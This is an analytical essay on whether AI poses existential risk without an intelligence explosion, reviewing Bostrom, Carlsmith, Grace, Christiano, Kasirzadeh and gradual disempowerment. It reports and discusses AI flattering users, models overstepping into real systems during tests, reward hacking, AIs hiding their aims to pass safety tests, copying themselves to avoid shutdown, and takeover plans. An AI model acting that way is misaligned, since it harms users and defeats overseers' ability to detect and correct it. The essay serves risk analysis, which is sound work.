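Some failures are harder to notice because users like them. People enjoy agreement, so a company that trains a model on users' approval may teach it to flatter them, even if nobody at the company wants that. This is mild misalignment, but it can be dangerous for someone who is desperate or losing touch with reality. OpenAI's GPT-4o was notorious for flattering users. Transformer describes its extreme sycophancy as arguably a form of emotional manipulation that may have played a significant role in several suicides.

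The direct evidence is weaker here than for cyberattacks. According to the Australian Department of Industry's summary, *International AI safety report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues found increasing evidence of real-world harm from both misuse and malfunction. They consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and nonconsensual sexual images, but systematic data on how often this happens and how severe it is remain limited. They also report experiments in which AI-generated content influenced people as effectively as human-written content, though experiments can't show how often people use AI for manipulation outside the laboratory.

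The suicides show how hard it is to establish a cause. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. Among 700 million people, that would be about 63,000 deaths a year, or 1,200 a week, even if AI had no effect. Many of those people will have talked to a chatbot beforehand, and some may have turned to it because they were already in crisis. A transcript in which a model encourages someone's despair is good evidence that the model behaved terribly. To find out whether chatbots increase or reduce suicides, we would need to compare similar people who did and didn't use them, and count those whom a chatbot persuaded to seek help.

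Better models won't necessarily solve the problem. Claude Opus 5.5 is more capable than its predecessor, but in Anthropic's tests of longer conversations it handled requests about surveillance and influence operations less well, and its results on mental health were about the same. People may also check a more reliable model's work less often, so that its remaining mistakes do more damage.

Transformer admits that the harms so far are not on the scale that dominates arguments about catastrophe. Many separate tragedies could add up to enormous harm, but a sudden catastrophe would also require an institutional failure, in which somebody puts an unreliable system in charge of something that can kill many people at once and removes the staff who would have noticed the mistake. Richards and colleagues' example of a flaw in an automated nuclear weapons system fits this description. So would a bad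 update to a model that many hospitals or power companies depended on. Marcus's worry about access seems strongest here, because an institution can give a mediocre system far more power than it could have gained through its own intelligence.

An ordinary malfunction is very unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people can usually withdraw a faulty system once they see what it is doing. It becomes an existential risk only if the damage is irreversible before anyone can react, as it might be in a nuclear war, or if people can no longer switch the system off.

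## Can people lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion?

Most faulty machines stop being dangerous once somebody switches them off, but Bostrom's superintelligence becomes too powerful to stop before anyone understands what it is trying to do. A critic who rejects the intelligence explosion may conclude that this danger goes away, because an AI that improved gradually would show its faults while it was still weak, and engineers would correct them as they do in airplanes.

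### What the sudden jump does in Bostrom's argument

Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, finds three features in Bostrom's book. It treats misalignment as the source of the danger, it assumes a discontinuity in AI's capabilities, and it concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely. Misalignment leads to catastrophe in the book largely because the discontinuity does three jobs:

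- It gives one AI a decisive strategic advantage. A system that leaps ahead of all the others has no rival that could stop it. If AI improves smoothly, the second-best system should be only slightly weaker.
- It makes a treacherous turn possible. If AI improves smoothly, clumsier systems should come first, and people should catch some of them trying and failing to hide their aims.
- It rules out trial and error. People can't learn from their mistakes if the first AI that seriously misbehaves is already too powerful to correct.

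A discontinuity differs from an intelligence explosion. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* illustrates the difference with weapons. Guns improved through many small inventions, faster after the Industrial Revolution than before, but without a sudden leap. A nuclear chain reaction, by contrast, can't start until everything it needs is in place. An intelligence explosion could resemble the history of guns, since AIs that speed up research a little will probably come before AIs that speed it up enormously. There could also be a jump without an explosion, as in the computing overhang that Muehlhauser and Bostrom described. But an explosion is the best-known reason to expect a jump, so the fear of losing control of AI is hardest to justify in a world with neither.

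### Why an AI might go wrong in any case

An intelligence explosion doesn't explain why an AI would have harmful aims. In *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, Krakovna (2015) describes six dangers that don't depend on one. She thought an explosion was fairly likely, but would have expected general AI to pose an existential risk even if she had known that an explosion was impossible.

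1. Companies, governments and researchers have reasons to keep making AI more powerful until they reach physical limits, which are probably well above human ability.
2. An AI with almost any goal can use more computers and has a reason to avoid being switched off.
3. Machines do what people ask for instead of what they want. Researchers once used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. It produced a makeshift radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers.
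4. Human values are hard to write down. If you told a self-driving car only to reach the airport as fast as possible, it would ignore speed limits and pedestrians.
5. An AI could understand our values perfectly and still not adopt them. People know what evolution selected them for, but they eat sugar because they like it.
6. An AI with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers. Keeping it offline is inconvenient, so many researchers would be tempted not to.

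The worry about writing values down is dated, because developers now train models on enormous numbers of examples. Any leading chatbot can infer that a passenger in a hurry doesn't want to run anyone over, but a model that can infer this can still act badly. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways in which training can go wrong. First, developers can reward the wrong thing. The designers of a boat-racing AI rewarded it for scoring points, and it steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. Second, developers can reward the right thing in too few situations. Researchers trained an AI to gather apples and avoid monsters, and it learned to pick up shields, which it kept doing in places without monsters, where shields were useless.

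These mistakes happened without any jump in capability, and they were harmless because the systems were weak. Krakovna's list makes it plausible that much stronger systems would have similar faults. It does less to explain how an AI could defeat people who had watched it improve. She answers that governments and universities react slowly and may not keep up with an AI that reaches or passes human level "over months or even years". But a few months would still be a fast takeoff, and her answer is weaker if people have decades.

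### Could AI gain the upper hand without a jump?

To take control by force, an AI would have to be better at attacking than people are at defending themselves. A sudden leap to superintelligence would give it that advantage, but Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, argues that such a leap isn't necessary. If attack is easier than defense, a small lead in one field, such as biological warfare, might be enough. In Sotala's example, an AI releases deadly plagues and then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure.

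Sotala also describes what would hold such an AI back. If it runs on electricity from power plants that need human workers, it would lose its power if it destroyed civilization before it could run the plants itself. This obstacle should shrink as people automate more factories and power plants, even if AI itself improves slowly. The AI's goals matter too, because one whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi could use very crude means, whereas one whose goal is for living people to be happy would need a gentler plan, which might take more skill.

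Alex Mennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, argues that an AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage without an intelligence explosion. An explosion starts when AIs are sufficiently better than people at building AI. An AI has a decisive advantage when it is sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its goals. Mennen saw no strong reason to think that shaping the world would be harder for machines than building AI. Programming has since become one of the things AI does best, which makes it less likely than it seemed in 2017 that the advantage would come before an explosion.

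Mennen's other reason has held up better. An AI that can build a more capable successor would face the same alignment problem we do. It may not know how to give the successor its own goals, and may therefore decide not to build it. If alignment is very hard, an intelligence explosion becomes less likely, but the AI that already exists is no safer.

Mennen thinks an AI would be less dangerous without an intelligence explosion. It would surpass people by a smaller margin, so its attempt to take control would be more likely to fail. Containment would be more useful, people would probably have more warning, and several AIs might become dangerous at about the same time.

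It has proved difficult to show that one actor could get decisively ahead if AI progressed gradually. Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue that this could happen in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. After criticism he planned a better version, but never wrote it because he realized that the original argument "made a big mistake".

But AIs could take control from people without any one of them getting far ahead of the rest. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees have very little power even though no single human rules the world. Bales and colleagues mention two ways AIs could become powerful without being far cleverer than people. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of AIs could work together, and people may hand over power because AIs are useful, as when an army lets AI control its drones.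 An AI may not need formal authority. Sotala imagines one that only advises a company but has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by overruling it.

Without a jump in capability, the argument that a single AI will dominate the world is much weaker. The argument that people could lose control to many AIs has to assume instead that most of the capable ones are misaligned at the same time and don't help people against each other. This is plausible because companies train their models in similar ways and run huge numbers of copies of each. But if even half of the AIs were reliable, people could use them to contain the others.

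### Would people notice in time?

If AI improves gradually, the first AIs that try to deceive people should be bad at it. Carlsmith compares them to children, whose lies adults can easily spot. He calls such early misbehavior a "warning shot" and thinks it should worry us a lot when it comes.

It is harder to know what to conclude when the warnings stop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI is as likely to be misaligned as not, and that an aligned one always passes its safety tests. If the tests catch nine out of ten misaligned AIs, the chance that an AI that passes is misaligned is

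0.05 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 9%.

Now suppose a cleverer generation fools the tests nine times out of ten. The chance is then

0.45 ÷ (0.5 + 0.45) ≈ 47%,

so passing the tests has told us almost nothing. In both cases, all the developers see is a model that passed.

Carlsmith gives two reasons to fear the second situation. If developers penalize a model for lying, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. An AI that understands why power is useful may also understand what happens if people catch it seeking power. The period of clumsy attempts could therefore be short even if AI improves slowly. A treacherous turn is still possible without a sudden jump in ability, but it is less likely because some AIs will misjudge their chances.

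People may also notice a problem and still be unable to correct it. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel for the optimistic view that, if progress is gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should see it well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't go on building systems that keep failing in horrible ways. A laboratory that sees a model trying to open a Bitcoin wallet can easily shut it down, but it would be much harder to remove an AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

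Carlsmith thinks people might well correct such failures, but he wouldn't rely on it. They may find a patch that hides the symptom without fixing the cause. A company that uses a slower, safer method may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a few reckless developers are enough to put pressure on everyone else. He compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

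His own counterexamples are nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back after well-known accidents, and human cloning, which people have mostly avoided for ethical reasons. But these technologies were fairly easy to do without, because countries could burn coal and gas instead and few people wanted a clone. A very capable AI with a known fault could be worth a fortune to its owner, and may behave well enough most days to seem worth the risk. Gradual progress gives people time to learn by trial and error, but they also have to be willing to stop using something profitable.

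### How likely is it?

Carlsmith's argument for existential risk doesn't assume that AI progress will be fast or discontinuous, that one project will be far ahead, or that AI will improve itself, which are the things people usually mean by a takeoff. He considers AIs that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, persuasion or hacking. These AIs can be worse than people at other things, so they don't have to be superintelligent.

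He estimated the probability of each of his six premises, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events, to estimate the same probabilities.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such AIs at a reasonable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
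| It is much harder to build AIs that won't seek power in unintended ways than AIs that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these AIs seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises multiply to about 5%. He called them unstable, and when he tried low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The superforecasters' overall estimate was 1%, although their numbers in the table multiply to about 0.2%.

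The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. According to the table, they roughly agree with him about the chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. Their estimate is about 10% and his is 14%. But the chance that humanity permanently loses power is about 5% on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.5% on theirs, so most of the disagreement is about whether people can recover from a disaster that has already happened. Someone who sides with the superforecasters on that can still consider misaligned AI a serious danger.

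Carlsmith denies that people invented this argument to replace one that had failed. He thinks the central idea was always that advanced AIs with the wrong objectives would have reasons to take power from people, and that a sudden takeoff was never essential. This describes his own argument fairly, but Bostrom's relied on a sudden takeoff more than this suggests. Carlsmith was still concerned in late 2025, when he left for a job at Anthropic and wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was "substantially more worried" about existential risk from misalignment than was typical there.

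### Gaps in the basic case

Carlsmith's argument still shares several steps with Bostrom's. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, thinks many of these steps have gaps, including the step from useful AI to AI that pursues a goal relentlessly. A thermostat turns the heating on and off, a better one might also open the windows, and an extreme one would influence the culture and build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees. Customers want AI that gets things done, but not AI that goes to such lengths. Similarly, employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in surprising ways.

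Grace also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. Yudkowsky had argued that losing even one human value, such as our dislike of boredom, could make the future worthless. Grace answers that a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, but an AI trained on photographs of faces almost never does. If AIs learn values as well as they learn faces, the remaining errors may be no larger than the differences between people's values. Grace acknowledges that the comparison fails if an AI only pretends to have learned human values.

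An AI with slightly wrong values might still have no reason to take over. Grace says that controlling the universe would probably help her find romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort, so she has never considered it. Many AIs might be in the same position, especially if their goals are short-term.

If there is no intelligence explosion, her most important objection is that human power comes from what other people have discovered and built. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project needed about 100,000 people for several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat cleverer than any human therefore shouldn't be able to invent decisive weapons alone.

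This is convincing about one AI, but 100,000 copies of an AI that can do a good physicist's job would be something like a second Manhattan Project, and they wouldn't need houses or schools. Grace accepts that the total amount of thinking matters. AIs that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, and AIs as capable as a million human civilizations probably could. Without an intelligence explosion, the total might take decades to get that high, giving people time to learn to handle attempts to grab power.

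She also applies the whole argument to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from ours, seek power and can do things no individual could, but hardly anyone expects them to wipe out humanity. The best answer uses Flint's observation that powerful systems have always needed people as parts. A company that planned to kill everyone would struggle to keep the staff it needed to carry out the plan. An AI might not need staff, but an argument for AI risk has to include a reason to think so, and the basic version doesn't.

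Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely. Several of the gaps she finds in the argument for AI risk would be much smaller if there were an intelligence explosion. An AI vastly more capable than all of humanity wouldn't need human society, and could take over with so little effort that even a modest goal might justify it. Her objections therefore support those who say that the explosion is what makes AI special, although her objections still leave some risk without one.

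### What today's models show

Grace and Carlsmith wrote before companies let AI models work by themselves for hours at a time. Their arguments can now be compared with some real cases. OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered its users to an extreme degree, and Claude models entered three organizations' real systems during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

None of these models was superintelligent, and no intelligence explosion produced them. A company doesn't want its model to harm the people who confide in it, and a test isn't supposed to reach outside organizations. So misalignment, in the broad sense that includes using means developers did not intend, doesn't depend on Bostrom's picture. One of Grace's more optimistic possibilities was that demand would mostly be for AIs that transform inputs without trying to bring anything about. The spread of AI that acts by itself makes that look less likely.

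But none of these cases resembles a takeover. A model that flatters people for their approval, or goes too far in a hacking test, is more like the boat that circled for points than like an AI waiting for a chance to take over. Such cases provide no evidence for the later premises in Carlsmith's argument, on which he and the superforecasters disagree most.

They do give some support to Garfinkel's view that problems will show up early, since people noticed them while the models were still weak enough to switch off, but this doesn't show that anyone has removed the cause.

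### Is there only one real test?

Such early warnings wouldn't reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much, since they argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that lessons from weaker systems won't carry over to superintelligence and that humanity will have only one chance to get it right.

Their view is strongest if we grant that progress is gradual. Until now, people have always been able to shut down the AI they were testing. An AI that would like to take over but can't has a reason to behave well, so it behaves the same way as an AI with no such wish. At some point, perhaps after decades of small improvements, a model will be able to take over. It may be barely more capable than the one before, but if it wants to take over, good behavior will no longer be its best strategy. Developers can't safely find out beforehand what it would do with a real opportunity, because they would have to give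 it one. A simulated opportunity may not fool a model that is good at recognizing tests. If developers misjudge the model and it takes over, nobody will be able to correct the mistake.

Small changes can have sudden effects. One participant in the discussion collected in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* mentions the space shuttle Challenger. The seals in one of its boosters got too cold before launch and failed to hold back hot gas, which destroyed the shuttle. A gradual drop in temperature can make a seal that was holding fail outright.

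Several reviewers think that Yudkowsky and Soares reintroduce the discontinuity without defending it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak says they implicitly assume a sharp threshold between superintelligence and everything below it, and cites their remark that the central difficulty is "navigating the gap between before and after". Clara Collier says their conclusion requires current AIs to be so unlike superintelligence that today's research is irrelevant. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks they imagine an AI going "from zero to scary" too fast for anyone to notice, and doesn't understand why they do.

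The philosopher William MacAskill objects that the book skips the most important period, between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. He argues that people could first align an AI slightly below human level, use it to help align the next one, and so on up to superintelligence. They would also learn more from each generation about what the first superintelligence would be like.

According to MacAskill, Yudkowsky thinks the speed of progress doesn't matter much, because preventing a takeover is "first try or die" either way. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who has debated the question with him, similarly describes the position as holding that there is a crucial change between AIs that can't take over and AIs that can, however gradual progress is. Shlegeris complains that defenders of this position keep switching between saying that something will happen and saying that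 it would happen even if progress were gradual.

The answer is right about the stakes. If any AI is ever able to take over, there must be a first one, and a failure at that point could be permanent even without a jump in capability. But MacAskill quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's point that having to succeed on the first critical try is different from being unable to learn anything before it. Pilots have to avoid a fatal crash on their first flight with passengers, but they learn a great deal from simulators beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that work with earlier AIs will be poor preparation for the first critical try, and a gradual path makes that harder to believe. Some earlier AIs will probably overestimate their chances of taking over and get caught trying, and researchers may learn to detect harmful aims before an AI acts on them.

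For disaster to be nearly certain, as the book's title implies, a dangerous threshold is therefore not enough. AIs' ability to deceive people would also have to improve faster than people's ability to detect deception, until an AI could win. This might happen without an intelligence explosion. MacAskill's plan would make it worse if one of the early AIs already hid its aims, because people would be relying on that AI to check its successors.

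## Can AI cause a catastrophe slowly?

Some researchers think AI could ruin humanity's prospects slowly, much as climate change results from billions of decisions to burn fuel, hardly any of which does noticeable harm. A takeover, by contrast, would happen at a particular time, even if AI had improved gradually for decades beforehand. On one account of slow catastrophe, a series of disruptions weakens society until it collapses. On another, society keeps running, perhaps very well, but people gradually lose their say in it. In its basic form, neither account requires an intelligence explosion or an AI that plots against anyone.

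### How small disruptions could add up

Toby Ord has written that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes him as an example of the usual view that the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event. She calls this view the decisive hypothesis. Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller disruptions build up over time and weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

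She takes the mechanism from systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a complex system affect each other. When one power station fails, others have to carry its load, which may overload them too. Similarly, one AI's mistake can grow as other AIs build on it. Some effects also feed back into their own causes. If a government watches its citizens more closely and they resist, it may respond with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round.

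Kasirzadeh's worked example is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into homes through smart refrigerators and mirrors, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash the financial markets, riots follow, and people who have learned to distrust everything they see don't cooperate with efforts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail because conditions are so unusual. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and no government can organize a response.

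The hypothesis requires damage to outpace repair, and a long list of harms isn't enough to establish that. In an invented example, a society starts with 100 points of resilience. If AI's disruptions remove five points a year and repairs restore five, the society can go on like this forever. If disruptions remove six points and repairs still restore five, it loses one point a year. A shock that removes 40 points would be survivable at first, but after 60 years it would use up all the resilience the society had left.

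The example also doesn't fit the hypothesis perfectly. Kasirzadeh says that in a fragile society "a modest perturbation" could set off the collapse, but a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society.

She considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity or its prospects, and answers that the modern world is much more closely connected. Covid-19, for instance, began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. That shows how far a shock can spread, but not that the damage would be permanent. The same connections helped vaccines to spread, and most economies recovered. A collapse is existential only if something stops the survivors from rebuilding, and the example doesn't show what that would be.

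### AI as a factor in other dangers

AI might not have to cause that last step itself. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use Ord's term "existential risk factor" for something that may not threaten humanity's future directly but makes an existential catastrophe more likely or harder to deal with. The standard example is a war between great powers, which could push them to use nuclear weapons or to invent something worse. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think AI may already be such a factor, even without AGI.

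One of their causal paths involves relations between countries. If American and Chinese leaders each believe that the other country is about to overtake theirs in AI, both have reasons to cut corners on safety, build autonomous weapons and cooperate less on everything else. Another path involves companies' power relative to governments. In 2021 the Australian government proposed to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country, before the companies and the government reached an agreement. Governments may also struggle to make such companies withdraw a dangerous product.

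This version of the worry requires the least capable AI, but the risk it describes is very hard to measure. Suppose the chance of a nuclear catastrophe this century is 5%, the figure that Shulman and Thornley took from Ord, and that rivalry over AI raises it by a fifth, to 6%. The extra percentage point would be terrible, but nobody could detect it. AI might also lower the risk, for example by helping to verify arms treaties. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make it plausible that AI can worsen other dangers. They acknowledge that it could also help with existential risks, but they don't try to work out the net effect.

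### The outages of November 2026

A week of technology failures in November 2026 looked to some people like the beginning of a slow collapse. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, that Microsoft's email and office services failed around the world on November 11. Two days later, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years. Payments at JPMorgan Chase ran late on November 16. The next day, Apple's App Store had problems and the National Security Agency lost a network it uses for classified messages.

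The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that attackers had caused them. Microsoft traced its failure to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug.

AI did play an indirect part in some of the failures. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, and organizations hurried to install the patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said this patching caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that Brian Moynihan gave a similar explanation for the banks' problems. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*,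 quotes an unnamed congressional official who said organizations were pushing through more patches at once "than the system was designed for".

Brett Goldstein (2026), a former chief information officer of Chicago, recalls in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* that his staff used to wait before installing a patch, so that others could find out whether it broke anything. Attackers were exploiting the PHP flaws within days, so waiting has become dangerous. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,100 vulnerabilities in November alone.

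The officials' statement and the patching explanation are compatible, because the NSA and the banks could have had separate faults while under the same pressure. But there is no good evidence that this pressure caused the failures at Microsoft or the aviation agency. The cluster as a whole may be a "lumpy coincidence", in the words of a New York magazine writer quoted in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026).

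The episode gives some support to the first steps of the accumulative hypothesis. A tool that finds flaws in software can disrupt a bank across the country without anyone intending it. But the episode doesn't support the later steps. The grounded planes flew again the same day, and their grounding didn't bring down the banks. The patches also closed holes that attackers could have used, so the systems may have been stronger at the end of November than at the start. We don't know whether the month should add points to the invented numbers or subtract them.

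The hypothesis would gain support if similar failures took longer to repair each year, if a failure in one industry increasingly caused failures in others, or if the number of known but unpatched flaws kept growing. It would lose support if recoveries got faster, or if organizations changed their methods after an outage and then had fewer. A rising count of incidents would be weaker evidence, since wider use of AI will produce more incidents even if society recovers fully from each. Kasirzadeh calls for monitoring of this kind but doesn't say where the critical thresholds are. Until someone does, the hypothesis will be hard to refute, because a believer can interpret any quiet year as a hidden build-up.

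### Getting what we can measure

People could also lose control of a society that never collapses. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) starts by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try many messages and see which work. If you want to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, trial and error is little help, because nobody can check the result in time to learn from it.

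Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between how well we pursue easy-to-measure goals and hard-to-measure ones, because it is an extremely powerful form of trial and error. Police can bring down reported crime by preventing crimes or by discouraging complaints. A company can raise its profits by making better products or by manipulating its customers and regulators. For a while, people will notice the tricks and improve the measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for people to understand, and AI takes over improving the measures too. People do get richer in the meantime, so sensible observers disagree about whether anything is wrong, and a country that slows down falls behind the others.

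Teachers already teach to the test and companies give their shareholders flattering figures, but societies still correct many of their mistakes. AI could help them do so, by explaining a complicated policy to Bob or by showing that the police chief's statistics are misleading. Christiano's story depends on the tricks improving faster than people's ability to see through them, even with AI's help. He shows that this is plausible, but not that it is likely.

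The second half of Christiano's post describes something closer to a takeover. Training may produce some AIs that seek influence and are capable of a treacherous turn, while society comes to depend on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover if they failed together. Then a war or natural disaster causes a few systems to fail, and the failures spread. The AIs that seek influence now have more to gain from controlling what remains than from cooperating, and Christiano thinks people probably couldn't get rid of them afterwards. Unlike Kasirzadeh's example, this scenario gives a reason for the collapse to be permanent, but it also requires misaligned AI.

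Christiano calls a fast takeoff a key risk factor and says he is scared "even if we have several years", so he isn't relying on slow progress either. Several years is slow compared with Cegłowski's robot, but it would give a parliament very little time to act.

### Becoming unnecessary

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control even if every AI does what its owner asks. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because institutions need them to function. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this second kind of influence because we have never seen a society without it.

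Pay for work has made up around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Companies make coffee because people want it and have wages to buy it with. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for human work, companies that keep their staff will lose to competitors that replace them, and less money will go to workers. Young people may see this coming and stop training for jobs that AI might soon do, which would make them even easier to replace. Companies will then gradually make less of what workers want and more of what is wanted by whoever, or whatever, has the money.

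**Culture.** Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroys its followers tends to run out of them. If AIs also write, recommend and pass on ideas, a harmful ideology could keep spreading even as it destroys the people who believe it. A small example of AIs passing something on is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it online, their writing ended up in training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality with a little prompting.

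Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies and has an automated police force needs its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their people.

The state could replace lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would interrupt the simple path in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which leads from widespread use of AI through lost jobs to people who can't afford to live. But it wouldn't restore people's influence, because they would rely on payments from a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

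Norway makes the comparison with oil less discouraging. It was a well-established democracy when it found oil and still is one, so good institutions can survive when a government relies less on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its citizens as nurses, officials and soldiers, and no country has yet had a government that didn't need its people for anything.

### How capable would AI have to be?

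These stories differ a great deal in what they assume about AI:

| Slow route | How capable AI has to be | Does AI have to be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes another danger worse, such as war | Existing systems may be enough | No |
| Disruptions add up until society collapses | In Kasirzadeh's example, able to replace about 40% of jobs | No |
| Society pursues whatever it can measure | Better than people at finding ways to reach measurable goals | Yes, in the mild sense that it serves the measure and not the intention |
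| Automated systems fail together and compete for control | Able to outthink the people and machines that check it | Yes |
| People become unnecessary | Better or cheaper than people at nearly all work | No |

None of the routes requires an intelligence explosion. But anyone who doubts that AGI is possible can dismiss the last one, because Kulveit and colleagues assume that machines will compete with people in almost every role. If AI did most work but not all of it, that may not be enough for this route. A strike by a few thousand air traffic controllers can ground a country's planes, and people who did the last tenth of the economy's essential work would have similar power. Christiano's first story also requires more than a collection of specialized tools. A later summary of the debate about it has a section headed *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*.

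This risk doesn't require superintelligence. An AI accountant of average ability is good enough for a company if it costs a tenth as much as a human one. People could become unnecessary even if AI never gets far beyond the human level, so someone can take this existential risk seriously while rejecting most of Bostrom's picture.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as passive. In their scenarios, he argues, every feedback loop makes things worse, and people don't seriously resist as catastrophe approaches. But workers have resisted technologies that threatened their jobs. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. The people AI threatens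 now are often highly skilled, which may help them organize. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

He is right that the scenarios pay too little attention to resistance, though he overstates the point. Citizens do resist in Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, and she allows for temporary recoveries. His examples are also mixed evidence. The textile workers failed to stop the looms, but their country's factories still needed workers, and later generations used that need to win higher wages and the vote. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would remove the need for workers that made later protests effective.

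Differences between countries protect people only if the cautious countries can stay cautious. A country that kept humans in charge of its economy and army might become poorer and weaker than its neighbors, and then have to choose between copying them and depending on them. The strength of this pressure depends on how much better automated economies and armies work. Countries have kept expensive labor laws and environmental rules for decades despite foreign competition, but they could not have kept relying on cavalry against modern armies.

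Jedlička still sees a risk that the expectation of very powerful AI will itself cause severe conflict between those who profit from AI and those who lose. So resistance may prevent gradual disempowerment but still contribute to the kind of breakdown Kasirzadeh describes.

### When would it be existential?

Most people already have almost no influence over the world economy, and few of them would call that a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In *relative* disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, but AI makes a growing share of the decisions. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

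The absolute kind could end in extinction, so it clearly counts as existential. Whether the relative kind does depends mainly on whether people could take back control. A rich society that lets AI run its railways has lost very little if it could take back control next year. If it never could, humanity would have permanently lost the power to choose its future, which is an existential catastrophe by the usual definition, even if everyone lived comfortably. Some people would still prefer that to the world as it is. If a few human owners kept control of the AIs, the result would be a tyranny, which could be just as permanent but would need a different explanation.

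Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labor's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create, and how hard laws are to understand. Rising wages wouldn't be very reassuring, because in their simple model wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete. It would be more reassuring if companies and governments regularly took work back from AI when the results disappointed them, because that would show people are still in charge. It would be a bad sign if they wanted to take work back but nobody remembered how to do it.

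## How well supported is the intelligence explosion itself?

The slow routes to disaster don't need an intelligence explosion, and most of the faster ones don't either, but an explosion might still be coming. Bostrom's version of it combines four claims:

1. AI can do AI research.
2. The gains feed back, so that better AI leads to still better AI.
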